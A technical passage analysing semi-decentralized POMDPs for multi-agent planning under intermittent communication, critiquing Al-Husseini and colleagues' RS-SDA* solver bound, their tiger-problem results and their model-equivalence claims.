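Robots can often restore a link by moving. *CoCoPlan* (2026) describes several ways to plan for connectivity. Some planners keep the robots close enough to stay connected all the time, which can interfere with their tasks. Others let the robots separate and arrange meetings, either between pairs or for the whole team at regular intervals. The paper's own planner, for robot teams in unknown environments, uses a branch-and-bound search to schedule tasks and communication together and adapts the schedule as the robots discover new tasks.

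In the tiger problem, suppose both agents have listened twice without communicating and can walk to a place where the link works before they decide. Sharing what they heard would raise the value of the decision from 9.19 to 17.02, so the trip is worthwhile if its penalty is less than about 7.82. If they have listened only once, the limit is 14.815.

The cost of travelling to restore a link resembles a communication cost, but either agent can start a costly exchange alone. If both agents have to be in the right place to communicate, an agent that has just learned something useful can't call its partner there. They have to agree on the meeting in advance or make it depend on something both can observe.

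### The semi-decentralized POMDP

Al-Husseini and colleagues model links that depend on the state and the agents' actions. Their semi-decentralized POMDP (SDec-POMDP) adds a waiting time τᵢ until each agent i can next share information. If τᵢ is 0, the agent is in contact now.

After the environment moves from state s to s′, the new waiting times τ′ follow the probability distribution F(τ′ | s′, a′, τ), where τ contains the old waiting times and a′ is the next joint action. The agents can therefore influence the link by moving to a different state or choosing a different action. The name comes from semi-Markov models, in which the time between events can follow any distribution. On the simple on-off link, by contrast, an outage has the same chance of ending at each step, however long it has lasted.

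The agents share information through a blackboard, a common memory that only agents in contact can use. At each step:

1. Every agent in contact adds its own memory mᵢ to the blackboard and copies the blackboard's memory m_c into its own.
2. A central policy π_c chooses a joint action from m_c, and the agents in contact carry out their parts of it.
3. Every other agent chooses its action from its own memory, using a local policy πᵢ.
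4. The environment changes, and the agents get new observations and new waiting times.
5. Agents in contact store each other's latest actions and observations. The others store only their own.

The selector functions f, g and h control which memories, actions and observations, respectively, each agent can store. The model is an MPOMDP if the agents are always in contact and a Dec-POMDP if they never are. The standard version assumes that sharing is instant and error-free, and that all the agents in contact form a single group.

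In a team of two agents that both know when they are in contact, everything on the blackboard is common information during contact. In a larger team, two agents may share information that a third doesn't have. The blackboard then holds more than the common information, and the coordinator method can't replace the two agents' shared memory with a belief that the whole team knows.

### Searching for a mixed policy

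The solver, RS-SDA*, extends RS-MAA*, the exact search for teams with no channel. Like RS-MAA*, it fills in a plan one small decision at a time, but each stage of its plan has two parts. The central part gives a joint action for each joint observation history, and the local part gives each agent an action for each of its own histories.

The central part can be large. After three rounds of listening in the tiger problem, a team with no channel needs an action for each of 16 local histories, while a team in contact may need a joint action for each of 64 joint histories. The solver reduces this number by merging joint histories that lead to the same joint belief. Here the joint belief depends only on the difference between the number of sounds from the left and from the right, so the 64 histories lead to seven beliefs. The solver also calculates the values of central plans by working backwards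 from the last step, and stores them for reuse.

Like RS-MAA*, RS-SDA* needs an upper bound on the value each unfinished plan could achieve. For each possible action, it separates the cases in which the agents will be in contact from those in which they won't. It uses the value with full sharing for the first group and the value without communication for the second, then averages the two values, weighted by probability.

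Al-Husseini and colleagues argue that this bound is never too low, because each part solves an easier version of the remaining problem. But a team that can never communicate again has a harder problem than one that has only lost contact for now. Suppose the tiger agents are out of contact with two decisions left, have no information, and know that the link will return after they next listen. Their expected reward is −2 for listening plus 12.815 for the final decision, or 10.815 in total, while a team with no channel can expect −4. A search that used −4 as its upper bound might discard the best plan.

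The bound described in the paper therefore doesn't guarantee an optimal result if contact can return. Some of the published results are still certain to be optimal because they equal the value with full sharing, which no team can exceed. The others are guaranteed to be optimal only if the program used a safer bound than the paper describes.

### What partial contact was worth

Al-Husseini and colleagues adapted four standard problems so that agents can share their histories only under certain conditions, and added a new problem about medical evacuation. Apart from the tiger problem, which needs a closer look, these are the values at the longest horizons they report, along with horizon 7 for the evacuation problem:

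| Problem | Where or when the agents can share | Horizon | No contact | Partial contact | Constant contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Fighting | At the same house | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box Pushing | On marked squares | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars rovers | Near an unfinished survey site | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers | Along the right side of the map | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
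| Mars rovers | Near an unfinished drill site | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | When one agent has arrived and the other is one square away | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| Medical evacuation | Same | 8 | 8.03 | 10.61 | 10.88 |

Firefighters gain nothing from partial contact. Even constant contact would add only about 0.09 to their reward, and to share information they must both go to the same house, while the fires at the other two may grow.

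The three Mars versions differ only in where the link works. Drilling requires both rovers at the same site at the same time, so they have to meet at drill sites anyway. A link there gives them almost the full benefit of constant contact. A rover can survey a site alone, and a link near survey sites raises the value from 10.18 to 10.55 at horizon 4 but adds nothing at horizon 6.

In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a boat must together pick up a patient and deliver them to a hospital. Each can tell only whether it has reached its current destination. A joint pickup earns 5 and a joint delivery earns 12, but an agent that attempts either one alone loses 6. The link opens when one agent has arrived and the other is one square away, which is when the first needs to know whether to wait. At the pickup, the link opens only if the aircraft arrives first. At horizon 7, this limited contact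 provides about 92% of the benefit of constant contact.

The solver ran out of its 16 GB of memory on this problem at horizon 8. It also ran out on Box Pushing at horizon 5 without communication. The published results still include values for both cases, so the value of 10.61 at horizon 8 may not be the exact optimum.

These results don't show how much the agents gained by going out of their way to communicate, because their tasks may have taken them through places with a working link anyway. Measuring the gain would require a comparison with agents that choose their routes without considering the link. The route experiment by Spaan and colleagues came closer to showing this gain, because its robots switched to an otherwise worse route when the link was better there.

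### Different hearing in the tiger results

The published tiger results seem to show that partial contact is very valuable:

| Horizon | No contact | Partial contact | Constant contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| 9 | 15.57 | 30.90 | 53.47 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |

The middle column describes a different problem from the other two columns, which match the standard hearing accuracy of 0.85. Without communication, the approximate solver by Koops and colleagues also reached 15.57 at horizon 9 and 15.18 at horizon 10. For a team that shares everything, working backwards from the last step gives 47.72 at horizon 8.

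The accuracy of 0.75 in the appendix by Al-Husseini and colleagues applies only to the middle column. The appendix also gives a 75% chance that the agents can share their histories when they both listen, but the published values don't reflect it. For a team that hears correctly with probability 0.75 and always shares, direct calculation gives 27.21518, 30.90457 and 34.72370 at the three horizons, which match the published values to all five decimal places. If sharing failed a quarter of the time, the values would be lower.

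The difference between 34.72 and 60.51 therefore comes from worse hearing, not from a worse link. For the middle column, the solver was in effect solving a problem with constant contact, which is much easier, so it needed less than a second at horizon 10, compared with 271 seconds for the team with no contact.

With the standard hearing accuracy and a 75% chance of sharing, partial contact is worth much more than the published figures suggest. Suppose both agents know when they are in contact, and then share everything they have heard since their last exchange. Whenever they are in contact and most of the sounds since the last reset came from one side, they could open the other door together, and otherwise listen. At horizon 8, this rule earns about 39.1, so the best policy earns between about 39.1 and 47.72. Contact that works 75% of the time therefore provides at least three quarters of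 the gain from constant contact.

### How far the model unifies the others

Al-Husseini and colleagues claim that the SDec-POMDP is equivalent to the MPOMDP, the Dec-POMDP, the model with a k-step delay, and the Dec-POMDP-Com, in which sending messages reduces the reward. The SDec-POMDP clearly includes the MPOMDP and the Dec-POMDP as special cases. But equivalence also requires translating the SDec-POMDP into the other models, and that part of the claim is weaker than it sounds.

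The translation from an SDec-POMDP to an MPOMDP adds the waiting times to the state and the blackboard as an extra agent. It also enlarges the observations so that one observation can contain the agents' entire histories. In the tiger problem, each agent has 6⁹, or about 10 million, possible histories after nine steps, and two agents have about 10¹⁴ joint histories. The translated problem can therefore be exponentially larger than the original. An efficient translation would put a NEXP-complete problem in PSPACE, which few researchers believe is possible.

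The translation also preserves the value of a given policy, but not necessarily the value of the best one. The MPOMDP version reproduces a policy by calculating what each disconnected agent would have done with its own information. But an MPOMDP planner can use everyone's observations, so it could find a better policy that the real agents can't carry out. Equivalent models can therefore have different optimal values. The tiger problem, for example, has a higher optimal value with constant contact than without communication.

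The paper concludes that the SDec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP. This holds for finite problems whose horizon is shorter than the number of states, but it needs a different argument from the paper's. The SDec-POMDP is NEXP-hard because it includes every Dec-POMDP as a special case. The guess-and-check argument that places the Dec-POMDP in NEXP also works here, because even the number of joint histories is only exponential in the horizon.

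The proof for delayed messages keeps the agents in contact at every decision and creates the delay by changing a selector function so that agents read the blackboard as it was k steps earlier. This is a reasonable extension of the model's definition, in which an agent reads either the whole blackboard or nothing, but it means that the waiting times play no part in representing a delay. For the opposite direction, the proof sets k to 0 and refers back to the translation into a Dec-POMDP. But under the paper's own definition, agents with k = 0 share everything at once. A delay longer than the whole run would give the Dec-POMDP instead.

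For costly messages, the proof relies on Seuken and Zilberstein's earlier result that messages can be modeled as ordinary actions and observations. It doesn't use the waiting times either. A more direct translation would add a costly action that puts the agents in contact, which the model allows because F can depend on the joint action.

The paper's conclusion also lists loss among the mechanisms the model unifies, but doesn't prove this. Random failures fit the model easily if both agents know about them. If only the receiver knows whether a message arrived, the standard selector functions don't fit, because under them an agent in contact always both reads the blackboard and adds to it.
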